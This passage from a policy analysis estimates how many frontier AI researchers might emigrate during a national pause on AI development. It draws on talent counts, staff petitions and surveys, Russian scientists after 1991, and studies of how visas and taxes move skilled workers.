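American commentators mention Yang Zhilin more than any other returnee. He earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, after internships at Google and Meta, and could have joined Apple. His supervisor recalls in The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) that Yang went back to China instead because he would have regretted not trying to start a company. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 model ranked alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. Yang was one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China. Of the other nine, one also founded a company, two took leading jobs at large technology companies and five became professors.

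This is a striking result for ten people, and it shows why a stay rate of 87 per cent can be less reassuring than it sounds. But Yang left as a new graduate with no experience of running a frontier laboratory, and took several years to build one. Most prominent departures since then have been academics. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) lists people ranging from a Nobel laureate to the creator of a plant-identification app, most of them university scientists.

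Researchers have also moved from China to the United States. He Kaiming helped invent the residual network, a design that most modern AI models use in some form, while working at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and works for Google DeepMind.

### How many people know how to build a frontier model

No public register lists the people who know how to build frontier models, but author lists allow a rough estimate of their number. Researchers at the Hoover Institution counted 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers. The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, some of whom worked in marketing, design or management. A team of several hundred therefore seems typical for one frontier model.

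Five American companies train models at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. If each employs between 400 and 1,000 people who know first-hand how to do this, the United States has about 2,000 to 5,000 of them. The figure of 400 comes from the author lists. The figure of 1,000 allows for engineers who keep the computing clusters running and for people who work on several models at once. It would be about a fifth of the staff of Anthropic, which had roughly 5,000 employees in mid-2026 according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a news digest. Six Chinese developers with teams the size of DeepSeek's would add about 2,000 more people. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

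Far fewer people understand the whole process. Only 31 of DeepSeek's 356 authors (about 9 per cent) appear on all seven papers. If a similar share of the American workforce has worked on successive generations of models, the equivalent group would be between 170 and 440 people. Appearing on every paper doesn't prove that someone could run the project, and some newcomers learn fast.

If 300 people left the United States during a pause, they would make up about 0.14 per cent of Zeki's 220,520 authors and inventors, and would barely show in the national statistics. But they would also be 6 to 15 per cent of the 2,000 to 5,000 people with frontier know-how, and nearly as many as DeepSeek's entire list of authors. At the ordinary departure rate of 2.3 per cent a year, that group would lose about 45 to 115 people annually, so 300 would be several years' worth of departures at once. If most of them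 came from the core, a foreign laboratory could acquire most of what the American companies know about training large models.

Where researchers moved would matter as much as how many left. Over half of DeepSeek's authors with known careers had never worked outside China, and none of the core contributors to its R1 model held a foreign degree. A laboratory like that already has most of the basic skills, so emigrants would mainly save it time on problems that Americans had already solved. They could teach a new laboratory in the Gulf far more, but it would have few researchers to learn from them.

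### Does know-how travel with staff?

Learning by hiring is economists' term for picking up another company's methods by recruiting its employees. In the largest study of this effect in AI, *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used over 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to map the movement of AI workers among more than 16,000 American companies. They then tested whether companies that had hired from heavy investors in AI produced more than their own staff and capital would predict.

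Hiring workers from AI leaders raised productivity two to three times as much as hiring ordinary IT staff, after allowing for the number of workers involved. The estimate comes from a Cobb–Douglas production function, the same kind of formula as in the worked example of leakage above, and it supports that example's assumption that newcomers can make a whole organisation more productive. Successful companies might find it easier to recruit from AI leaders, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. The result held in a test for this that used differences between states in how strictly courts enforce non-compete agreements, the contracts that stop employees from joining a rival.

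Recruits from companies with few layers of management and constant experimentation brought large gains, while those from more rigid companies brought little. Wang and colleagues think the first group had learned to handle many parts of a project, while the second knew only their own part. If they are right, a foreign laboratory would learn more from a handful of generalists than from a larger group of specialists. Even hiring very good people doesn't guarantee success. Meta reportedly offered leading AI researchers packages worth 200 to 500 million dollars in 2025, and in October of that year it laid off more than 600 people from its AI division.

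Li and colleagues found that AI workers tend to join companies that other AI workers have joined. In 2022 the most popular tenth of companies took 73 per cent of AI hires, up from 56 per cent in 2010. A company that moved closer to the centre of the network formed by these moves tended to be worth more the following year than others with as many AI staff, but only by about 2.3 per cent for a typical improvement in position. If emigrants behaved the same way, they would gather at a few foreign laboratories, where each would add more to frontier work than an isolated expert could.

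Both studies cover mostly ordinary businesses that use AI, and job changes within a single market. A retailer that hires a machine-learning engineer from Amazon can rent computing power almost immediately, but a new frontier laboratory abroad would first need tens of thousands of chips, and its recruits might have left behind the internal software they relied on. The studies are therefore good evidence that know-how moves with people, but much weaker evidence of how quickly it would lead to a frontier model.

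### Ordinary moves and a ban

All these people moved, or stayed, while frontier work was legal in the United States. Those who returned to China told The Economist that they did so for jobs, interesting opportunities and their families. Others have worried about visas, which can also keep people in place. Some Chinese researchers avoid travelling because they fear that American officials won't let them back in, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). A pause would change little about families or visas, but it would take away frontier work, which may be the main reason that many of the 87 stayed. The ordinary departure rate could therefore greatly underestimate how many would leave during a pause. It could also be about right, if companies kept paying their researchers and most of them found other projects they liked.

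Migration counts record very few people who had to choose between their work and the country they lived in, because someone who falls out with an employer can usually find similar work without leaving the country. Yao Shunyu, for example, left Anthropic in 2025 partly because he strongly objected to its public statements about China, but he moved to Google, another American frontier developer. During a national pause, Google would have to stop as well, so it is hard to tell from these counts how many researchers would then move abroad.

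## What researchers say they would do: comply, change work or leave

No published survey has asked AI researchers whether they would move abroad during a pause. The closest evidence comes from surveys on related questions, a study of Russian scientists who lost their funding after the Soviet collapse, and what staff at AI companies said and did in 2026.

### Four possible responses

A researcher whose work becomes illegal can stop and either take leave or change fields. They can also switch to work that is still allowed, such as safety research or building products from existing models. To continue the banned work, they can emigrate to a country without a pause, or break the law by training models secretly at home or logging in to machines abroad.

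Switching to permitted work takes the least effort, because a company that wanted to keep its staff would reassign them even if they made no decision themselves. Emigrating takes a job offer, a visa and usually a family's consent, so far more people may wish to continue their old work than would move abroad to do so.

Researchers who moved abroad to continue their work could also be breaking the law. In 2022 the United States restricted what its citizens could do for Chinese chipmakers, wherever they lived, and many engineers stopped work to comply. If a pause applied to citizens abroad in the same way, an American who joined a laboratory in London to train larger models would be committing an offence.

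### What researchers think of slowing down

The largest recent expression of staff opinion is "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people signed within about a day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but did not want a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

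A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a slightly later count that compares the signers with each company's staff on LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The share among researchers is probably higher, since LinkedIn's totals also include sales staff and recruiters. Signers risked little, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Even so, nearly a quarter of those on the saved list signed anonymously.

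Seventy signers added comments, and many wanted a slowdown only if other countries joined. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Others had doubts about the whole idea. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. The statement is therefore poor evidence that staff would welcome a unilateral pause.

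Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about how to govern it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks and the best ways to address them, and predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority.

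Larger surveys have measured worry more often than support for particular rules. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) summarises, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. But worried researchers don't necessarily want a ban. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed about 250 AI researchers on what governments and developers should do about AI that might have experiences of its own. Most opposed a government ban, which scored −0.91 on average on a scale where negative numbers mean disagreement, while a call for developers to adopt safeguards now scored +0.79. The survey is one of the few to have asked AI researchers directly about a ban, but its topic is very different from frontier training, and many respondents may have thought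 such systems harmless or impossible.

### Where researchers said they might move

The best survey on migration is seven years old. For *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning, and 524 (17 per cent) completed the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019. Of these, 209 lived in the United States, 54 in the United Kingdom and only 21 in China. The survey listed ten countries, leaving out the one where the respondent lived, and asked which ones the respondent had more than a one-in-four chance of moving to within three years for work or study.

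Among respondents living outside the United States, 58 per cent named it as a country they might move to. Britain came next with 35 per cent, followed by Canada (28), Switzerland (25) and France (16). China attracted mainly people who had studied there, and 53 per cent of respondents with a Chinese first degree thought they might move there. Even among those living in the United States, who were the most likely to list no country, only 37 per cent did so.

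Zwetsloot and colleagues also asked people what mattered to them when they considered moving, and let them choose as many reasons as they liked. A pause would affect some of these reasons much more than others.

| Reason | Share who called it important | What a pause at home might change |
|---|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% | Frontier work would vanish at home, but would exist abroad only where there were enough chips |
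| Lifestyle and culture | 79% | Very little |
| Political climate of the destination | 66% | A government that welcomed AI research might appeal to opponents of the pause |
| Personal relations in the destination | 60% | Nothing |
| Easy immigration or incentives there | 47% | Other governments might offer quick visas and money |
| Immigration difficulties where they live now | 24% | Foreign staff who lost their jobs might also lose their visas |

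The first row is the best evidence in the survey for the view that researchers would leave. Nearly everyone cared about professional opportunities, and a pause would remove the ones that frontier researchers value most. But good work abroad is seldom enough by itself to make people move. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 2,314 readers of the journal *Nature*, mostly American and European scientists. More than 60 per cent expected China to have the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8 per cent said they would move there. They also cite a survey of people who had left the United States after earning a doctorate in AI there. Job opportunities were a highly relevant reason for 58 per cent of them, and family and friends abroad were for 57 per cent. An American researcher with no family or friends abroad would have only the first of these reasons to leave.

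People also seem to overestimate how likely they are to move. If 63 per cent of the American residents each had at least a 25 per cent chance of going abroad within three years, at least 16 per cent of all the American residents should have left. The careers that Sheehan and Zhuang traced imply that about 7 per cent leave over three years. The comparison is rough, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed only researchers of Chinese origin, and the pandemic closed borders a few months after the survey. But it suggests that a poll about a pause would exaggerate how many people would emigrate.

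Another problem with such a poll is that respondents would know politicians might read it. Opponents of a pause could threaten to leave to prevent it, and anyone who planned to break the law would have good reason to keep quiet. A useful survey would at least have to state how long the pause would last, whether salaries would continue and which countries still allowed the work. Zwetsloot and colleagues had no reason to ask about this in 2019, when OpenAI was a small laboratory and Anthropic did not exist.

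### Russian scientists after the Soviet collapse

In the survey literature, the closest parallel to a pause comes from Russia. State funding for science there fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, and Western governments feared that specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would sell their skills abroad. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) tested how realistic this fear was and whether Western aid to the scientists had reduced the danger.

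Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture that Ball gave in December 2004, describes a survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Of those surveyed, 21 per cent would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their fields. Older scientists, women and people in the Moscow area were less willing, and experience of weapons research made no difference. The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the survey team into its institutes, so the results leave out many of the people who worried Western governments most.

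Half of the respondents had received Western grants meant to keep them in civilian work at home. Of these, 12 per cent would consider moving to one of the four countries, compared with 25 per cent of those who had never applied or had been turned down. (If the groups were equal in size, these figures should average 18.5 per cent, not 21, so Ball must have calculated at least one of them on a different basis.) Ball concluded that "the programs work".

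The grants may have had a smaller effect than this difference suggests. Funders presumably chose the stronger applicants, who also had better prospects in Russia and less need to consider Syria. The International Science and Technology Center, one of the programmes the study evaluated, also funded the study. Even if the grants caused the whole difference, about one recipient in eight was still willing to go.

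Being willing to consider a move is also very different from moving. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that a Pentagon adviser estimated that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons. Some people who were willing found no one to hire them. Igor Domaradskij, a former institute director desperate for work, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992. A year later he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia, and reportedly got no reply.

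Know-how also left Russia even when the scientists stayed. Parrish and Robinson (2000) report that its spread increasingly involved foreigners who came to study weapons technology at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed one such programme for Iranian students in St Petersburg. If a government paused AI development and counted only the engineers who left, it would miss similar transfers, such as a foreign company sending its staff to take courses with idle American experts.

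Russian scientists could legally continue much of their work after the Soviet collapse, but nobody paid them, so a Western grant restored most of what they had lost. AI researchers would probably still get paid during a pause, but they could not continue their work. A salary for safety research would not give them that work back, and might persuade fewer of them to stay. Far more people would also consider moving to London than to Pyongyang. On the other hand, few AI researchers are poor enough to take whatever job they can find.

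### What staff did in 2026

Some researchers have already given up frontier work while it was still legal. Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon left the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep.

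Others moved to work that a pause would allow. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes leaving for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI systems. Earlier that year, several prominent people, including the head of Anthropic's safeguards research, quit AI companies with warnings about safety or ethics, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

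In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, called on staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio 2026). He admits that there are real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources. He also uses the appeal to recruit for LawZero, his nonprofit in Montreal, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than 200 million dollars. An American who took a job there would count in migration statistics as an AI researcher lost to Canada, although no dangerous work would have moved.

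These cases are weak evidence that researchers would comply with a pause. They show that some people will give up money and interesting work because of the risks, but such people would have been the easiest to persuade. Such cases are also rare. Zarkesh, who quit Anthropic in the summer after leading a research infrastructure team, notes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that few people leave the company.

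Many who share Coxon's fears have stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Coxon described former colleagues as resigned to the race happening and trying to make their own part of it as safe as they can. Benton thinks many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people would take their places if they stopped.

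Under a legal pause, a worried researcher could stop work without handing it to a less careful colleague, because nobody at home could legally take it over. But the same concern about who does the work could lead a few worried people abroad. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains the decision to take a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's models after years of studying AI risk. If someone thinks careful people should be wherever the most powerful AI is being built, and a pause moves that work to another country, they might feel a duty to take a job there.

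### Who would be most likely to go

Some people at AI companies want the work to continue for its own sake. One OpenAI employee who signed the July statement was "not in favor of stopping", looked forward to a future with many superintelligent AIs, and promised to fight any permanent pause. David Krueger, a critic of the industry and one of the researchers behind the 2025 interviews, told Canadian legislators why he thinks people carry on, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He said they think somebody else would do it anyway, they want to make a great deal of money, and some of them want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. His account is hostile, but any of these motives could still apply after a move abroad.

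*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear a Chinese lead. Zarkesh describes a related belief inside Anthropic, that if the company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead is altruistic. Staff who think this way have strong reasons to oppose a unilateral pause, and perhaps to lobby for its repeal, but hardly any reason to join a Chinese laboratory, since that would help China take the lead. They might follow their own company to a friendly country if it could move.

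The people who left would therefore tend to be the least cautious, as Belrose expected. In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 frontier researchers are seriously worried about AI and 300 are not. If 2 per cent of the worried researchers and 20 per cent of the others emigrated, 14 worried and 60 unworried researchers would leave. They would make up only 7.4 per cent of the workforce, but about four-fifths of them would be unworried. If the unworried emigrants gathered at one laboratory, it might have nobody to object to taking risks.

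This selection may be weaker in reality than in the example. Hubinger and many others work at a frontier company despite believing that AI could kill everyone, so worry alone is a poor predictor of what someone will agree to build. If Marks is right about senior staff, the people who understand the whole process of building a model are more worried than average and perhaps less inclined to emigrate, so selection might also reduce how much know-how went abroad. But each worried researcher who follows Bengio's advice and resigns before a pause leaves the companies with a less worried workforce, and a larger share of the remaining staff might be willing to emigrate.

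### What holds people in place

Family is the most obvious reason to stay. A researcher with a working partner and children at school would have to persuade them to move, though a pause would affect only the researcher's career. Young, single staff can move more easily, and AI companies employ many of them.

If companies in the United States responded to a pause with layoffs, some foreign engineers would have to leave the country even though they had been willing to comply. An engineer on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, while American citizens can stay whether or not they have a job. Engineers whose companies moved them to safety or product work instead would keep their jobs and visas.

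Companies usually give staff their shares in stages, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest, which ties staff to their employer. Coxon's decision is striking because Anthropic was then preparing to list on the stock market at a value that could approach two trillion dollars. But a pause would weaken this tie just when a government needed it, because shares in a company that isn't allowed to build better models would probably be worth less. Staff who had already sold some shares could afford to move or stop working.

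The prospect of returning to their old work would give researchers the most reason to stay if the pause were short, because those who went abroad might find that neither the government nor their former employer wanted them back. After several years, they would have much less reason to wait. But foreign laboratories would gain most from hiring them in the first few months, while their knowledge was still new, so the best offers would come early, when waiting still seemed worthwhile.

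## Studies of how visas and taxes move skilled people

To show that a particular rule made people move, a researcher has to know what the same people would have done without it. Migration counts show only that people moved, and surveys show only what people expect to do. Simple comparisons between places don't help much either. For example, California has high income taxes and many AI researchers, but that doesn't mean high taxes attract them.

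The best causal evidence available on how skilled people respond to rules comes from natural experiments, since no government will assign AI pauses to countries at random. In a natural experiment, a government changes a visa or tax rule in a way that affects some people or companies but not similar ones. If the two groups followed the same trend before the change and diverged after it, the change probably caused the difference. However, none of the studies below concerns a ban on the work itself.

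### Jobs that moved abroad when workers could not come

The annual limit on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 for the 2004 fiscal year, when a temporary increase expired. The cut made hiring harder for companies that had relied on these visas but had little effect on others. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, the economist Britta Glennon (2020) linked visa records to data on American multinationals and their foreign affiliates to study how companies that relied on the visas responded. She also used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008, which selected applications at random.

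After the limit on H-1B visas fell, companies that depended on H-1B workers increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27 per cent more than other companies did, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). Canada, India and China gained most. India and China already had many skilled workers, and Canada was close by and readily admitted foreigners. The multinationals best placed to shift work abroad hired about 90 employees there for every 100 visas the government refused.

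This result should worry a government planning a pause, because it concerns companies that already have offices abroad and can pass work to them without asking anyone to emigrate. Google, for example, already does much of its frontier research in London.

But the visa limit left companies short of people to do legal work, whereas a pause would make the work itself illegal at home, however many people they had. They would gain nothing from hiring an extra engineer in Toronto unless that engineer could train models on machines the pause didn't cover. The programmers whom companies hired abroad after 2004 needed little more than a desk and a network connection. The figure of 0.9 is also a ratio of jobs to refused visas, so it can't serve as a leakage rate for research.

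### Top inventors and taxes across countries

Unlike visa limits, high taxes make a country less rewarding to work in without closing it to anyone. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015) used patent records to follow inventors between eight rich countries from 1977 to 2003. It focused mainly on "superstars", the top 1 per cent of inventors, whose incomes are usually high enough for the top tax rate to matter. It compared them with slightly less successful inventors in the same country, who faced the same economy and universities but paid the top rate on less of their income.

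The results are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in the number of superstars in a country when the share of income they keep after tax changes by 1 per cent. The elasticity was about 1 for foreign superstars and only 0.03 for those in their home country. If a government raised its top tax rate from 40 to 46 per cent, a top earner would keep 54 cents of an extra dollar instead of 60, a fall of 10 per cent. A country with 1,000 foreign superstars and 1,000 of its own would eventually have about 100 fewer foreign superstars and three fewer of its own.

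Some of this contrast arises because most people live in their home country, so even a large proportional rise in emigration hardly changes how many remain. Suppose 970 of a country's 1,000 superstars live at home and 30 live abroad. If three more leave, the number abroad rises by 10%, while the number at home falls by only about 0.3%. The foreign figure also reflects people who never come, not just people who leave.

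An American pause would probably drive away a larger share of researchers than a Chinese one, even if both governments let everybody leave, because foreign-born researchers are much more common in the United States than in China.

Akcigit and colleagues also found that inventors at multinational companies responded more to tax differences, presumably because they could transfer without changing employer. Inventors responded less when their company did more of its research in the country where they lived. American AI companies do most of their research at home, which should help keep people there, but this effect would weaken if a pause led a company to build up its research abroad.

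A country without a pause could try to attract researchers by cutting their taxes. *How tax rates influence the migration of superstar inventors*, a summary by three economists of their research, describes a Danish reform that temporarily lowered top tax rates for highly paid foreigners and attracted many more of them. It also mentions a study in which professional footballers responded to tax rates, but cautions that footballers are unusually young and mobile. Young AI researchers with no children may resemble the footballers more than they resemble the average inventor. The United Arab Emirates already charges no personal income tax, yet few AI researchers have moved there. Low taxes abroad are less attractive to Americans because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

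### Why a state would lose more people than a country

*The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) examined the same question for moves within the United States. It used all American patents filed between 1976 and 2010 to identify star scientists, meaning those with the most patents, and to record when they moved between states. It then compared the number of moves between each pair of states with changes in the tax difference between the two states.

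The long-run elasticity was 1.8 for personal income tax and 1.9 for corporate income tax. Since scientists do not pay their employers' corporate tax, the second figure suggests that many moved because jobs did. An earlier version of the paper gave 1.6 and 2.3, so the values depend somewhat on the method.

Two checks make it more likely that the taxes caused the moves. Moretti and Wilson found no effect of corporate tax in states that tax a company only according to where it sells, so that moving its scientists hardly changes its tax bill. They also found no sign that local research companies had been doing better or worse in the years before a tax change.

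Moretti and Wilson's elasticity of 1.8 describes the yearly flow of movers, while the figure of 0.03 describes everyone who lives in a country, so their ratio does not mean that people are 60 times as responsive within a country as between countries. Converting both into numbers of people gives a fairer comparison. Suppose that 50 of a state's 1,000 star scientists ordinarily leave each year, and that their after-tax earnings there fall by 10 per cent relative to other states. An elasticity of 1.8 implies about ten extra departures every year in the long run. If the same fall happened across a whole country, it would lose about three of its 970 resident citizens in total.

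American citizens should therefore be much more likely to leave California over a state pause than to leave the United States over a national one. The difference is smaller for foreign nationals, who respond strongly to conditions in any country that isn't their own. They may also find moving to Texas harder than their American colleagues do, because a new employer has to file visa papers for them.

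Moves also take time. Moretti and Wilson found only a small effect in the short run, so a state that lifted its pause after a year might see few of the departures expected in the long run.

### The American visa fee

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment for each new H-1B worker from abroad, the largest recent change to the cost of admitting skilled workers. Employers had previously paid a few thousand dollars. The order did not apply to renewals or to foreigners already in the country on student visas, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026).

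*Few Employers Paying the New H-1B Overseas Hiring Fee* (2026), a March note from the law firm Rajulaw, reports that a government lawyer told a court that only about 70 employers had paid the fee. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites official figures showing that petitions for workers outside the country fell by 91.2 per cent. The drop grew from 81 per cent in the fee's first full month to more than 97 per cent in its last, although the government called it a short-term shock.

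Much of the drop came from employers choosing different people. Bloomberg Law's *Workers' H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* (2026) reports that at several large immigration firms, well over half of clients' lottery entries succeeded in spring 2026, compared with about a third in earlier years. Workers already in the United States took places that might have gone to people abroad. Companies were also hiring fewer people as they put money into AI, so the fee doesn't explain the whole fall in entries. Some work may also have left the country, as Glennon's results would suggest. Reuters mentions that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has moved to expand in India after changes in visa processing, but nobody has yet measured how many jobs the fee sent abroad.

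The courts then stopped the government from collecting the money:

- In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reports.
- On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, according to Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*.
- On 18 September Trump extended the order for another year anyway, while appeals continued.
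- A federal judge in California also threw out the policies that put the fee into effect, because the agencies had not followed the required procedure, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

Meanwhile the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a replacement that would reach more people. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every new visa under the annual limit, including those for foreign graduates of American universities. In October the department also proposed charging for the period of work experience that many of these graduates complete before they get the visa. Under DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), the first period would cost $70,000 and any later one $30,000.

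Fees on this scale would matter much less to a frontier laboratory that offers researchers millions of dollars than to a hospital or a small software company. If Britain or Canada paused AI development and the United States did not, the fee would hardly stop American laboratories from recruiting the best British or Canadian researchers. It would do more to keep out junior engineers, and it might persuade foreign students to start their careers outside the United States whether or not any country paused.

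The episode also shows that a receiving country can reduce arrivals quickly. Petitions from abroad fell by four-fifths within about a month, whereas the adjustments in the tax studies took years. A government that wanted to help another country's pause could presumably do the same by refusing entry.

### Ways into other countries

Several countries have visas designed for skilled people, which an engineer leaving the United States could apply for. The table gives the main rules and official targets for processing times, though individual cases can take longer.

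| Route | Is a job offer necessary? | Official waiting time | What the holder may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Global Talent visa | No, but most applicants need an endorsement from an approved body | Up to eight weeks for the endorsement, then about three for the visa | Work for almost any employer for up to five years |
| Canada's Global Talent Stream | Yes | About two weeks for the employer's application and two for the permit | Work for the employer that applied |
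| EU Blue Card | Yes, with a salary above a national threshold | At most 90 days | Work in one member state, and move to another more easily after a year |
| UAE golden visa | Depends on the category | Varies | Live there for up to ten years without a sponsor |
| China's K visa | No | Varies | Take part in research, exchanges and business |

China introduced the K visa on 1 October 2025 for young graduates in science and technology. Its main new feature is that applicants need no invitation from a Chinese employer, but the official description does not make clear whether holders may take an ordinary job. It is too early to judge the visa from China's 2025 migration figures, which cover only its first three months.

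Visa waiting times are short enough that researchers could move abroad even during a brief pause in AI development. A well-known researcher could expect to reach London in under three months, and someone with an offer from a Canadian company might get to Canada sooner. Selling a house and finding schools could easily take longer than getting the visa.

Demand can also appear quickly. In July 2023 Canada offered open work permits to 10,000 people who held American H-1B visas, and applicants filled every place within two days. The permit let them work for almost any Canadian employer. But applying cost little and didn't commit anyone to moving, so the rush shows that many people wanted a second option, and many of them may never have used it.

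General visa totals are even weaker evidence about frontier researchers. Dubai issued about 158,000 golden visas in 2023, including many for property investors and family members, yet the United Arab Emirates gained only about 30 AI authors and inventors in 2025. EU countries issued about 89,000 Blue Cards in 2023, mostly in Germany, but Germany still lost slightly more AI researchers in 2025 than it gained. People who can get a generous visa still need a reason to move.

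Unlike an EU citizen, a Chinese or Indian engineer with a Blue Card in Paris would generally have to spend a year there before moving to Berlin under the card's easier rules. If France paused AI development, some foreign researchers would therefore be slower to leave than French ones, the reverse of the pattern in the tax studies.

### Foreign staff who lose their jobs

If a pause led to layoffs, the 60-day limit on finding a new sponsor could force some H-1B workers out of the country. Laid-off H-1B workers would not have to enter the lottery again, though, and could start work as soon as a new employer filed its petition. Recent graduates on practical training may spend a total of 90 days unemployed, or 150 with the extension for science and technology graduates. Workers transferred from a company's foreign office on an L-1 visa are in a weaker position, because that visa does not let them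 switch to an unrelated American employer.

In ordinary times a good AI engineer could find a new sponsor within 60 days. A pause would leave frontier staff from several companies looking for jobs at once, with the same specialised skills. Most could probably still find work at a bank or an ordinary software company, but some would have to accept the first offer or go home. Foreign researchers with permanent residence could stay without a job, but they could lose that status if they were away for long, which gives them a reason not to try a year abroad.

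Some of those who went home would add to leakage unintentionally. For example, an engineer who never wanted to leave California might return to Beijing and join a leading Chinese laboratory.

The government could easily prevent most of these departures by extending the 60-day period for the length of the pause, or by letting researchers from paused companies stay without a sponsor. If a pause relied on layoffs and immigration rules didn't change, it would force out the people who, on Akcigit and colleagues' evidence, are already the most likely to leave.

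### Applying an elasticity to a pause

The elasticities for inventors can give a rough forecast. The numbers of researchers and the size of the loss below are invented, but the total number of researchers is within the earlier estimate of 2,000 to 5,000 Americans and foreigners with frontier know-how in the United States.

1. Suppose there are 3,000 such people, of whom 1,500 are American citizens and 1,500 are foreign nationals.
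2. A pause leaves their pay unchanged but takes away their frontier work. Suppose they would each have given up 30 per cent of their after-tax pay to keep that work. The reward for staying then falls to 0.7 of what it was.
3. The number who remain is the original number multiplied by 0.7 raised to the power of the elasticity. For foreign nationals, with an elasticity of 1, this is 1,500 × 0.7 = 1,050.
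4. For Americans, with an elasticity of 0.03, it is 1,500 × 0.7^0.03, or about 1,484.
5. The country ends up with 450 fewer foreign nationals and 16 fewer Americans, a loss of 466 people.

The answer depends heavily on the second step, because nobody has measured how much frontier researchers value the work itself.

| Value of frontier work, as a share of pay | Fewer foreign nationals | Fewer Americans | Share of the 3,000 |
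|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 5 | 5% |
| 30% | 450 | 16 | 16% |
| 50% | 750 | 31 | 26% |

These are long-run losses, spread over several years, and some of the 450 missing foreign nationals would be people who never arrived. If a third of them never arrived, 300 foreign nationals and 16 Americans would leave. If one in three of those who leave finds frontier work abroad, about 105 people, or 3.5 per cent of the workforce, would continue the work the pause was meant to stop.

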